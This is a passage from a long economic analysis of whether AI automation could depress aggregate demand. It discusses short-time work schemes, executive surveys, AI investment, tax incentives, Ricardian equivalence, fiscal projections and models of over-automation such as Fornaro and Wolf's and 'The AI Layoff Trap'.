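The jobs then disappeared, and two years after joining the scheme, workers were no more likely to be employed than similar workers whose firms had laid them off, according to Giupponi and Landais's earlier summary, *Subsidising labour hoarding in recessions* (2019). Italy's recession was long, and the least productive quarter of firms were almost four times as likely to join as the most productive quarter. Workers at low-productivity firms had no lasting gains, while those at high-productivity firms were still better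 off than laid-off workers three years later.

The scheme also slowed hiring at other local firms, because it kept workers with employers that had poor long-term prospects. It may still have been worthwhile. Giupponi and Landais estimate that without it, Italian unemployment would have been almost two percentage points higher during the recession, though productivity would also have been about 2% higher.

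Making a short-time work subsidy last longer may not save more jobs. In December 2012, Germany unexpectedly doubled how long firms could claim its subsidy, from six months to twelve, but only firms that had joined the scheme after June benefited. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) compared workers at firms on either side of the cutoff. A year later, those at firms with the longer subsidy were only 0.3 percentage points less likely to be out of work, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

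Over four years, wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more at firms with the longer subsidy than at other firms, apparently because the other firms held pay down to avoid layoffs. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the extension worked mainly as a wage subsidy. That makes it a poor way to save jobs, but it could still support aggregate demand because better-paid workers can spend more.

The German results may depend on workers being able to find other jobs. When firms used up their subsidy, more workers left, but almost all of the additional leavers moved straight to another employer, even in places with high unemployment. If AI reduced openings at many employers at once, fewer workers could make such a move. Short-time work might then prevent more unemployment than it did in Germany, but only if the government paid for it for as long as openings remained scarce.

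Until the end of 2026, German firms can claim short-time work benefits for up to 24 months (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld*, 2025). Responding to this extension, the main employers' federation, BDA (2025), said that short-time work suits temporary slumps and cannot cure structural problems. Germany's Institute for Employment Research, IAB (2024), had criticised the previous extension on similar grounds and preferred short-term stimulus combined with longer-term restructuring and training.

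### What executives expect from AI

Most firms have not yet changed their staffing because of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% reported that it had not affected their employment over the previous three years.

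Executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years than it had over the previous three. On average, they thought it would cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a cut of 1.2% and British ones 1.4%. The British figure had risen quickly, from 0.8% in early 2025.

These averages may understate the cuts. Executives chose from five ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every cut of more than 5% as 7.5%. About 8% of firms expected to cut more than 5%. If those firms cut 20% of their jobs, the overall average would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%. But the survey leaves out jobs at firms that do not exist yet, and those jobs would make the total loss smaller.

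Most executives don't seem to be planning for weak demand. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8%, so they were planning to sell slightly more with slightly fewer people. Their one-year forecasts of their own sales and employment have been fairly accurate, but they have much less experience predicting AI's effects over three years. They also could not easily foresee a slump caused by other firms' layoffs.

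American workers who answered the same questions were more optimistic, expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Yet most workers in the Boston Fed survey expected job cuts in their industry. Perhaps many of them think other firms will make the cuts.

### Cutting hiring before cutting staff

British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. This is roughly what one would expect from adjustment costs when a cut is small and gradual, since a firm that needs 1.4% fewer workers in three years can leave some vacancies unfilled. The Swedish manufacturers were responding to larger and more sudden losses.

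It also fits the employment gap among young American workers, which came mainly from reduced hiring. But neither finding proves that firms are already hiring less because of what they expect AI to do later. A firm might hire fewer graduates because AI already does some of their work, or because interest rates are high. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow individual firms and check whether those that expected more from AI cut hiring before they started using it.

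Freelancers are even easier to drop than recruits, because a client owes them no severance and has usually spent little on training them. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), by Stevens of the expense-management company Ramp, uses the company's payment records to study thousands of firms that bought work through freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. More than half of the firms that used these platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

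Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had used them less. The heaviest users spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, while the next group spent 30 cents more. The true saving is probably smaller, because the data cover only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic and leave out the cost of staff who set up and maintain AI systems. The heaviest users also spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later fall may be unrelated to AI.

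If these figures were right and applied to all workers, AI purchases would replace only 3 to 30% of lost pay as a source of demand, and other spending would have to make up the rest.

But most of these firms' AI spending did not come out of their freelance budgets. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance platforms' share of their total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85%, a change more than five times as large. So firms were either using AI for work that freelancers had never done for them or cutting other spending that Stevens did not measure.

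### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

Since 2025, large employers including Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon, HP, IBM and Block have said that AI is one reason for their layoffs, according to Hartley and colleagues. But the researchers' own data showed no clear effect of AI on job openings or layoffs.

A few big companies could lay off thousands of people without much effect on national figures, and a survey that counts each firm equally gives a small bakery as much weight as Amazon. In the British data, larger firms expected AI to cut more of their jobs.

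A company that cites AI when it cuts jobs may have different reasons for doing so. AI may already do the work, or managers may expect that it soon will. The company may want to free up money to invest in AI, which is plausible at Amazon and Microsoft because both are building data centres on a huge scale. Or it may have hired too many people and prefer to tell investors about new technology. Press releases rarely give enough detail to tell which reasons apply.

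The true reason for job cuts affects demand. If Amazon cuts $1 billion of pay and spends the money on data centres, total spending does not fall at first, but it shifts from shops and restaurants to builders and chipmakers. If Amazon makes the cuts because it overhired, and keeps the money, spending falls, but AI is not the cause. The stated reason could affect workers' own spending more than the true one, because people who hear that AI took a colleague's job may expect to lose theirs too.

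### Why uncertainty delays some investment

Buying equipment is usually harder to reverse than hiring. A restaurant chain may be better off waiting to open a branch, because it cannot get back what it spent on the kitchen if customers stop coming.

Suppose a chain is considering a new branch that costs $100,000 to build. In a year it will know whether local demand is strong, making the branch worth $160,000, or weak, making it worth $60,000, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the chain builds now, it gains $10,000 on average. If it waits and builds only if demand is strong, it gains $60,000 half the time, or $30,000 on average. Ignoring interest, it should wait unless a branch built now would earn more than $20,000 during that year.

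Now suppose the branch would be worth either $120,000 or $100,000. The average is the same, but the chain would never regret building, so it gains nothing by waiting. Uncertainty can therefore reduce investment even when firms expect demand to be no worse on average.

This gives some support to premise 4. If firms couldn't tell how many of their customers would still have jobs, many would put off building shops and hotels. They would have less reason to put off using AI, because they can cancel a subscription within months if it disappoints. So firms could keep automating while their other investment fell.

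On this reasoning, data centre owners should wait, because their investment is extremely hard to reverse and nobody knows how much AI customers will eventually buy. They probably build anyway because they see an even greater risk in delay, which could leave them too far behind their rivals to catch up.

### How much lost consumer demand AI investment could replace

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of combined capital spending for 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of this spending is for AI, as Amazon also builds warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

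The increase of about $330 billion can be set against a fall in consumer spending. Americans spend more than $21 trillion a year. Suppose that everyone who loses a job to AI halves their spending, and that nobody else changes theirs:

| Share of US workers who lose their jobs | Fall in consumer spending | Share replaced if all the extra investment stays in the US | Share replaced if half of it does |
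|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2%, as US executives expect over three years | about $130 billion | all | all |
| 6% | about $630 billion | about half | about a quarter |

The boom is therefore big enough to offset the job losses executives expect, but not those in the Citrini scenario. The last column matters because much of the money goes abroad. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and American companies build some of their data centres in other countries. A country with many exposed office workers, few data centres and no chip industry could lose consumer spending and get very little of the investment.

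Investment would also have to keep growing to make up for the spending lost as more jobs disappear. If capital spending stayed at $740 billion in 2027, it would still be $330 billion above its 2025 level, but it would make up for no more lost spending than in 2026. Once companies had all the capacity they wanted, they would need only to replace old equipment. If they owned $1 trillion of chips that lasted five years, replacing them would cost $200 billion a year, far less than companies spend while expanding.

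AI investment would also go to different industries from those where households cut spending. Data centres create work for electricians, builders and makers of power equipment, whereas laid-off office workers cut back on meals out and holidays. British hospitality firms already expect AI to reduce their employment by 1.8%, and retail and wholesale firms expect a 2% reduction, the largest cuts in any sector. Waiters can't easily become electricians, so unemployment could rise even if total spending held up.

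Relatively few companies are responsible for the investment boom. In a survey of nearly 750 executives, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* found that more than half of firms had invested in AI, but that their productivity gains did not come mainly from giving each worker more capital. Most users of AI seem to buy it as a service, while the companies that sell it make the capital investments. If those few companies lost confidence in future sales, investment could drop quickly, perhaps just as consumers were cutting back.

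Premise 4 is about what firms do when demand weakens. The boom has not yet tested it, because US consumer spending has kept rising along with investment.

### Tax breaks for investment

A government that wanted firms to invest more in a slump could let them deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner. Suppose a firm buys a $100,000 machine and pays tax at 21%. Deducting the full cost immediately saves it $21,000 in tax. If it has to spread the deduction over five years, starting now, the saving is worth only about $19,100 today at 5% interest. Immediate deduction is worth about $1,900 more, or 1.9% of the machine's price.

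If the offer ends in December, a firm that planned to buy the machine in March can save that 1.9% by buying early, so investment rises before the deadline and falls after it. The incentive is stronger for equipment that firms would normally deduct over a longer period. If the deduction were spread over 20 years, the tax saving would be worth about $13,700, which is $7,300 less than with immediate deduction. Buying a few months early also makes little difference to how useful equipment is when it lasts for decades.

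House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, studied temporary US tax breaks for investment from 2002 and 2003. Firms bought much more of the long-lived equipment that qualified, but the effect on the whole economy was modest. Getting firms to buy equipment earlier is useful in a short slump, because demand will have recovered by the time investment drops back. If consumer demand were permanently lower, investment would drop back while the economy was still weak.

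Some firms may invest more in total, because the tax saving gives them cash they could not easily borrow. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, found that similar breaks raised investment in qualifying equipment by about 17% relative to other equipment between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, and firms responded only when the break reduced their tax bill straight away. A restaurant chain losing money would owe no tax and so get little immediate help, while a profitable firm that had just automated would get the full benefit.

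Such breaks could also speed up automation by making machines cheaper relative to workers. Employers already deduct wages immediately, so faster deductions for machines partly remove a tax disadvantage, though payroll taxes apply only to wages. Firms can usually deduct AI subscriptions immediately too, so for AI the breaks would mainly affect the cost of building data centres. Citadel Securities expects rising computing costs to slow job losses, and that effect would weaken if the breaks lowered the price of computing.

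The United States can do little more to encourage investment in a slump by speeding up tax deductions for equipment. In July 2025 Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately, so they have no deadline that would prompt them to buy sooner. The government would have to offer something more, such as a temporary tax credit.

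## Do households save to meet future taxes?

When a government borrows to support people who have lost work, somebody will probably pay higher taxes later. Premise 5 is that households expect this and save the support to meet those taxes, so the money adds little to aggregate demand.

### Why a household might save every dollar

In *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974), the economist Robert Barro argued that government bonds make households richer only if the bonds are worth more than the taxes that will pay for them. Suppose the government borrows $1,000 per household at 3% interest, pays it out today and raises each household's taxes by $1,030 next year. A household that saves the $1,000 at 3% will have the $1,030 it owes. It is no richer than before, so it has no reason to change its spending.

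Delay makes no difference. If the government waits 20 years, the bill grows to about $1,806, but so do the household's savings. If it never repays the debt and only pays the interest, it has to collect an extra $30 a year, which the interest on the saved $1,000 covers. Economists call this result Ricardian equivalence: borrowing now and taxing later has the same effect on spending as taxing now. It depends on several conditions:

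- The government's other spending plans stay the same. If it repaid the debt by building fewer roads, taxes would not rise and households could keep the $1,000.
- The government has to repay the debt, or at least pay the interest out of taxes.
- Households foresee the taxes.
- They care about the people who will pay. A 75-year-old who expects the bill to arrive in 2060 will save for it only to leave more to her children.
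- They can borrow freely. A household that wanted to spend more but could not get a loan will treat the payment as the loan it was missing.

Ricardo himself did not think people actually saved to meet future taxes. *Ricardian Non-Equivalence* (Eichenbaum, Guerreiro and Obradovic, 2026) quotes his remark that "the people who pay the taxes never so estimate them".

### When somebody else pays the tax

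Ricardian equivalence is about the timing of taxes. Support for displaced workers also moves money from one person to another, which can raise spending even if everyone expects the tax.

Suppose the government borrows $1,000, gives it to a displaced worker with no savings, and taxes a 45-year-old manager $1,030 next year. The worker spends the whole $1,000. The manager, who follows the permanent income formula, expects the tax and spends about $40 a year less from now on, so total spending rises by about $960 this year. If the government had instead taxed the manager $1,000 today, the manager would have made the same cut, and total spending would have risen by the same amount. The date of the tax makes no difference, as Barro's argument implies, but the support still raises spending because the worker has a much higher MPC than the manager. If they had the same MPC, the extra spending and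 the cut would cancel out.

Recipients of support would save it to meet future taxes only if they expected to pay those taxes themselves. That is hard to reconcile with premise 1, because a worker who thinks AI has permanently ended their earning power should expect to owe hardly any income tax. The workers most pessimistic about their careers therefore have the least reason to save for future taxes. A higher sales tax would still affect them, but they would pay only part of the total.

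Even if every household repays its own share, the equivalence can fail when some households can't borrow. *The Savers-Spenders Theory of Fiscal Policy* (Mankiw, 2000) models an economy in which some people plan ahead for themselves and their descendants while others live paycheck to paycheck. Campbell and Mankiw had earlier estimated that about half of consumers simply spend their current income. If that is right, a $1,000 payment to everyone raises average spending by $500 this year, and the $1,030 tax reduces it by $515 next year. In a short slump, the economy would have recovered by then, but in a lasting one, the tax would come due while demand was still weak.

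### Income taxes as insurance

Barro's argument works best if each household owes a fixed amount, whatever it earns. Real governments raise much of their money from income taxes, so people who earn less pay less. Barsky, Mankiw and Zeldes showed in *Ricardian Consumers with Keynesian Propensities* (1986) that this gives even a household with perfect foresight a reason to spend part of a debt-financed payment.

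The household from the earlier example of precautionary saving can illustrate this. It earns 100 today and will earn 90 tomorrow, or 40 if things go badly, which has a 20% chance. Now the government gives it 5 today and gets the money back tomorrow, at zero interest:

| Tax the household expects tomorrow | Share of the payment it spends today |
|---|---|
| 5, whatever it earns | 0% |
| 6.25 if it earns 90, nothing if it earns 40 | 17% |
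| None | 52% |

The expected tax is the same in the first two cases, but in the second the household keeps the payment if things go badly and returns it only if they go well. That makes the bad outcome less severe, so the household needs less precautionary saving.

Barsky and colleagues simulated people who face much larger risks, based on how widely American earnings vary over a lifetime. These people spent at least 28 cents of each dollar, or at least 45 cents if they were more averse to risk. Someone who ignored both the tax and the uncertainty would have spent 50 cents. People also spent more when the debt was repaid later. In one version with five generations, they spent 10 cents of each dollar if the second generation repaid the debt, 25 cents if the fifth did and 27 cents if nobody ever did.

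Barsky and colleagues included losing a well-paid job to new technology among the risks they considered. A worker who fears AI could reason that they will owe little tax if it takes their job and can afford the tax if it doesn't. But this insurance works only if some people do well while others do badly, because, as Barsky and colleagues point out, a government cannot insure people against a shock that hits everyone. If AI reduced most people's earnings at once, those who still had high incomes would have to pay far more tax.

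Future taxes can also add to the risk households face. If the government repaid its debt by cutting benefits, poor people would bear the cost and would have more reason to save. Barro noted that people who don't know how much of the tax they will owe may feel poorer for that reason alone. Nobody yet knows whether governments would fund support for people who lose jobs to AI by taxing wages, purchases or profits, so some households might save a little extra.

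### How much of the future tax do people take into account?

Economists have often studied how households spend US tax rebates, usually by comparing people who received different amounts. Adams and Matthes (2026) explain in *How Ricardian Are We?* that these comparisons cannot test premise 5, even when they find that people with a rebate spend more. Suppose one household receives $1,000, its neighbour receives nothing, and the first then spends $300 more than the second. The rebate may have raised the first household's spending by $300, or both households may have cut their spending by $300 to prepare for higher taxes, with the rebate returning the first to its original level. Both households will face the same future taxes, so comparing them cannot show how they respond to those taxes.

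Adams and Matthes therefore used figures for the whole US economy. Spending and taxes both rise in a boom, so a simple comparison over time would be misleading too. Instead, they looked at how both moved after many economic shocks that earlier researchers had identified. They estimate that households take into account only 19% of future taxes, or 13% when the measure of spending covers only nondurables. If *m* is the MPC and *a* is the share of future taxes that households take into account, they spend *m*(1 − *a*) of each debt-financed dollar. In this study, they spend 4.5 cents of it within a quarter, instead of the 5.6 cents they would spend if they ignored future taxes. The shocks explain only a small part of the changes in spending and taxes, so the estimate depends partly on the researchers' prior assumptions.

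Eichenbaum and colleagues randomly assigned about 6,000 Americans to one of three imaginary situations and asked how they would use a $1,400 government payment over the next year. People who imagined that only their household would receive the money planned to spend 31% of it, while those who imagined that every household would receive it planned to spend 33%. The difference was statistically insignificant, even though only the payment to everyone would noticeably raise the public debt and, with it, future taxes. People in the third group, who were asked to imagine that their own taxes would rise by $1,400 next year, planned to spend 27%.

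 Full Ricardian behaviour would have meant spending nothing extra in either of the last two groups.

Many people seem not to think about the public debt. The typical respondent guessed that US federal debt was 65% of GDP in 2023, when it was 119%. But inattention cannot explain why people still planned to spend 27% of the payment when the question spelled out the tax. Tight budgets probably explain some of this, since a household short of cash may gladly take $1,400 now and repay it in a year. In a model by Eichenbaum and colleagues, households have perfect foresight but face limits on borrowing. They spend 23% of a payment to everyone, compared with 32% of a payment to one household alone, so even perfect foresight would leave most of the effect on spending in place.

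The answers about the $1,400 were hypothetical, but a German survey about a real rise in debt found a similar pattern. Germany's public debt rose from 65% of GDP in 2007 to 81% in 2012. In early 2013, interviewers asked roughly 2,000 Germans whether the growing debt had changed how they spent or saved (Hayo and Neumeier, 2016, *The (In)Validity of the Ricardian Equivalence Theorem*). Only 7% had started saving a larger share of their income, 75% had changed nothing, and 18% were spending a larger share. People who placed more weight on the future were somewhat more likely to save more (10%, against 6% of the least patient), but they were also more likely to spend more. Those who knew more about the public finances were no more likely to save. The exact shares may be imprecise because it is hard for people to say why their saving changed during a financial crisis.

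Telling people about public debt may do little to make them expect higher taxes. In a randomised experiment on American households, *Fiscal Policy and Households’ Inflation Expectations* (2021) found that information about the current debt or deficit had little effect on the inflation they expected. This is only indirect evidence about taxes, but people who see no link between public debt and prices may also see none between debt and their own taxes.

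Premise 5 is therefore wrong if it means that households save all or most of their support to meet future taxes. They could plausibly save a small share for this reason, perhaps a tenth to a fifth. But these studies cover one-off payments and ordinary increases in debt, and people might pay more attention to the cost of supporting millions of displaced workers for decades.

### What AI could do to the public debt

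How much tax people should expect depends partly on whether AI improves or worsens the public finances. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, started from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They then added four possible paths for AI, with no change in policy:

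| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Effect on jobs | Debt in 2056, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 136% |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None | 126% |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 point | about 126% |
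| Lasting displacement | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | 126% |

(Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.)

In every scenario, AI leaves the debt lower than officially projected but higher than it is today. An American who believed these figures would still expect higher taxes or lower benefits at some point.

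That improvement may not last. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2 points. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let spending shrink relative to GDP, because many programmes have kept pace with it for decades.

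In the scenario with lasting displacement, extra growth is twice as high as in the others, but debt is no lower than in two of them because capital income is taxed less. Dynan and colleagues assume a 15% tax rate on the extra capital income, compared with an average of about 26% on the income of the richest fifth. If the gains had gone to that group's wages as well as its capital, debt would have fallen to about 81% of GDP.

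They also assume that additional capital makes up for the lost work, so output doesn't fall. They mention the risk that demand could fall short but do not model it, so their figures leave out the slump in which support would be most needed. They also leave out the cost of new support. In the last scenario, the number of workers falls by 6%, or about 10 million people in today's labour force. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost roughly 1% of GDP. If the cost rose evenly to that level over the 30 years, and interest rates were close to the growth rate, it would add about 15 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio, reversing nearly a third of the reduction from AI.

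### A shrinking tax base in Europe

European governments depend heavily on taxing work, so automation could leave them worse off even while the economy grows. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues calculate in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) that EU countries tax labour income at 37% and capital income at about 20%. At those rates, governments lose about $17 in tax revenue when $100 of income moves from wages to profits.

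In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and half that share in public services such as health and education. Output grows by 12%. If people want public services to grow along with the economy, the deficit before interest payments rises by 0.87% of the economy's output, almost entirely because labour receives a smaller share of income. If governments instead keep services at their present level, the deficit falls by 1.54%. Services could grow by about 7% without increasing the deficit.

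Bastani and colleagues assume full employment, so they leave out the taxes that unemployed people would stop paying and the benefits they would receive. In the main scenario, they also assume that Europeans own the capital. If the profits went to foreign owners, the deficit could rise even with no growth in services.

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average rich country in which both problems appear. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly unchanged in the most favourable scenario and 15% lower in the least favourable. Support for displaced workers brings the loss to as much as 28%. The losses occur partly because profits go to AI companies abroad, which is less of a concern for the United States because many of those companies are American.

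### One-off and open-ended support

Open-ended support should worry taxpayers more than a single payment. At 3% interest, a one-off $1,000 payment adds only $30 a year to the government's interest bill, whereas paying $1,000 every year permanently eventually requires $1,000 a year in taxes. People who overlook the cost of a single payment might well notice the cost of permanent support, especially if legislators pass a tax to fund it.

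Foresight also makes more difference when the tax will last. The American estimates of how families respond to lasting and temporary income changes give a rough idea. Suppose that displaced workers respond like the poorest fifth of families, taxpayers respond like the rest, and everyone normally spends all their income:

| Support | Extra spending by recipients | Cut by taxpayers who foresee the whole tax | Net effect | Net effect if taxpayers take a fifth of the tax into account |
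|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 once | $290 | $10 | $280 | $288 |
| $1,000 a year for good | $850 | $620 a year | $230 a year | $726 a year |

Taxpayers barely cut their spending in response to a one-off tax, so it hardly matters whether they foresee it. A lasting tax makes them cut spending by most of what they will pay. If they foresee all of it, open-ended support raises spending by only 23 cents per dollar of support. The true figure is probably higher, because better-off families don't spend all their income. The last column applies only while the government is still borrowing. Once taxpayers start paying, they will cut back whether or not they foresaw the tax.

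Faster growth could make that tax smaller. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP at 4% interest. If GDP also grows by 4% a year, the government can borrow to pay all the interest without raising its debt relative to GDP. If growth rises to 5% and the interest rate stays at 4%, the debt falls by about one point of GDP a year without a new tax. But if the interest rate also rises to 5%, the debt stops falling relative to GDP. The Congressional Budget Office expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth. In the scenario with shared gains, Dynan and colleagues estimate that debt would be another 12 points lower by 2056 if interest rates did not rise.

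## Models in which automation reduces total spending

The argument in five premises starts from what workers believe about their future. In two models from the spring of 2026, spending falls even if workers expect to be back at work within a month, because automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to the owners of firms and machines, who spend a smaller share of it.

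### When income moves to people who save it

Fornaro and Wolf divide the economy into workers and capital owners. Workers spend everything they earn each year. Owners, who make up a tenth of the population in the numerical version, enjoy holding wealth as well as spending it, and save a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Wages adjust slowly, so when firms need fewer workers, some people lose their jobs instead of everyone taking a pay cut.

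Machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. An advance in AI lets machines do more of them, which raises the share of income going to capital. Call that share *J*, so that the labour share is 1 − *J*. Workers, owners and investing firms buy everything the economy produces. Ignoring the cost of changing investment quickly, output *Y* is therefore

*Y* = (1 − *J*)*Y* + owners' consumption + investment,

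which rearranges to

*Y* = (owners' consumption + investment)/*J*.

Suppose that output is 100, *J* is 0.40, and owners' consumption and investment add up to 40. If *J* rises to 0.44 and owners still spend 40, output falls to 40/0.44, or about 91. At the old level of output, owners would receive 44 but spend only 40, so firms would sell only 96. Workers would then earn 56% of 96 and spend less, which would reduce sales again. Output would keep falling in this way until it settled at about 91.

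Owners' share of income rises to 44%, but total income falls to 91, so they still receive 40 and spend no more than before. Workers bear the whole loss, and their income drops from 60 to 51.

Investment stays flat in this model. Firms want more machines for each unit they produce, to do the newly automated tasks, but they expect to sell fewer units, and the two effects cancel. Investment would have boomed at full employment, so the economy also ends up with less capacity later. If firms became more pessimistic than this and cut investment by 2, output would fall to 38/0.44, or about 86.

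In their main numerical example, Fornaro and Wolf gradually raise the capital share from 40% to 43%, with technology that could increase output by 10%. Output instead falls by 7%, and their equations imply that employment ends up about 13% below its normal level. They chose the numbers to show that the effect could be large, not to predict a slump. They add that if AI sped up scientific discovery, the prospect of faster growth could raise investment and owners' spending enough to increase demand.

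### How a central bank could turn the slump into a boom

The slump occurs because the central bank in this version holds the real interest rate (the interest rate after inflation) where it was before automation. If it cut the rate as demand weakened, owners would have less reason to save and firms would have more reason to invest.

For the economy to sell 110 units of output with a capital share of 43%, owners' consumption and investment must together rise from 40 to about 47. Investment rises first, as firms build the machines the new technology requires. Workers' consumption falls at first because their share of income shrinks before output has grown much. Eventually they earn 57% of 110, or about 63, up from 60.

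US data suggest that the version with a passive central bank forecasts poorly. Workers' share of nonfarm business output has fallen from about 64% to 53% since early 2000. If owners' consumption and investment had not changed, the formula would imply that output fell by almost a quarter, but the economy grew. Interest rates were well below their 2000 level for much of that time, as the model would require, but growth had many other causes too. Rates were also close to zero for years after 2008, which left the central bank little room to cut them further.

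Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to relying on interest rates. One is inflation. Suppose output started at 100 and *J* jumped from 0.40 to 0.43 at once, but output at full employment rose by only 1% because firms hadn't yet built the new machines. Workers would have 57.6 to share instead of 60, so everyone could keep a job only if real pay fell by about 4%. If wages didn't change, prices would have to rise by about 4%. Once output had grown by 10%, workers would have 62.7 to share, and the pressure on prices would reverse.

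A central bank that refused to tolerate the early inflation would have to accept unemployment. It could face an unusual combination of fast productivity growth, a weak job market and rising prices. Kevin Warsh, whom Donald Trump nominated to lead the Federal Reserve, has argued instead that AI will hold inflation down and allow lower interest rates. Economists polled by the Financial Times rejected that claim, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, Warsh's claim could prove correct, but only after the first few years.

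A central bank also can't cut interest rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. After the investment boom fades, weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. Fornaro and Wolf start the rate on safe bonds at 0.5%, so it soon reaches zero, and output then stays below what the economy could produce. They set the floor at zero after inflation, which is too strict, because a central bank with 2% inflation could bring the real rate down to about −2%.

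Low interest rates could also encourage the automation that caused the problem. In *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), an earlier model by the same two economists, firms respond to lower rates by buying machines in place of workers, so a rate cut can reduce the demand for labour even while it raises total spending. The two economists' 2026 model leaves this effect out by assuming that firms always automate as much as technology allows. Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, criticised the 2021 model for treating workers and owners as a single household, whereas the two economists' 2026 model separates them. Ferlaino argues that the single household largely explains why, in the 2021 model, higher interest rates protect jobs by leading firms to replace machines with people.

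### Why Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies

An employment subsidy pays part of a firm's wage bill. In the example where *J* rises to 0.44, firms would pay workers 56 out of every 100 units of output. A subsidy of 4, or 6.7% of workers' total pay, would bring their pay back to 60. If the government taxed owners to fund the subsidy and owners still spent 40, output would return to 100. The tax would take money that owners would otherwise have tried to save.

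A cash payment of 4 to workers would raise demand by the same amount. Fornaro and Wolf prefer the subsidy because it also lowers the cost of employing people, so firms have less reason to raise prices. A cut in payroll taxes would work in much the same way. But if the economy were already at full employment, the extra spending would force the central bank to raise interest rates, and investment would fall. The model does not test whether real subsidies create many jobs.

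Ordinary benefits would also work well in this model. If they replaced half of workers' lost income, and owners again paid for them without spending less, output would fall to about 97 instead of 91. Workers spend every dollar whatever they expect, so a benefit is as effective against a lasting loss as against a temporary one. But the capital share doesn't fall back, so the benefits would have to continue for as long as it stayed high.

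### Why firms automate more than is good for them

A firm that replaces its workers saves money, but those workers then buy less from other firms. These lost sales are a demand externality. Fornaro and Wolf's model includes this externality, and Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas built their model around it. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), they ask why firms that foresee the damage would still replace their workers.

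Suppose an industry has *N* identical firms, each with 100 tasks to assign. In one of Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI can do a task for $30, so automating it saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or benefits and loses the other $70. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $35.

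The industry's *N* firms share its customers equally, so when a firm automates a task and the industry loses $35 in sales, that firm loses only $35/*N*. The firm also has to pay to adapt its business to AI, and this cost rises with each task, from $10 for the 10th to $60 for the 60th. The firm stops when automating the next task would cost it more than it would gain.

With seven firms, each firm loses $5 of its own sales for every task it automates, so it gains $65 per task and automates 65 tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in sales lost across all of them. Each firm's automation would then bring a gain of only $35 per task, and each would automate 35 tasks.

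In general, let *s* be the saving per task, *l* the industry's lost sales, and *k* the cost of handing over the very last task. The share of tasks that each firm automates is

(*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*,

while the share that would give them the highest joint profit is

(*s* − *l*)/*k*.

Subtracting one from the other leaves a gap of *l*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms:

| Number of firms | Tasks each firm automates, out of 100 | Gain in profit per firm | Income its workers lose |
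|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | about $610 | $2,450 |
| 2 | about 53 | about $460 | about $3,700 |
| 7 | 65 | about $160 | $4,550 |
| Very many | 70 | about $0 | $4,900 |

In a highly competitive industry, firms automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. They gain nothing from it, because the cost of adapting to AI and the loss of customers cancel out their savings on wages. The jointly best level, 35 tasks, is best only for the firms' owners. It would be lower if workers' lost income were also counted.

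Firms can all end up worse off by automating when AI saves each one less than its laid-off workers would have spent. Suppose there are ten firms and adapting costs nothing. Automating a task saves a firm $40 and costs the industry $50 in sales. Each firm gains $35 by automating, whatever its rivals do, because it bears only $5 of the lost sales. If all ten automate, each saves $40 per task but loses $50 in sales. A firm that was alone in not automating would save nothing and still lose $45 in sales because of its rivals' layoffs. An agreement not to automate would therefore collapse unless somebody enforced it.

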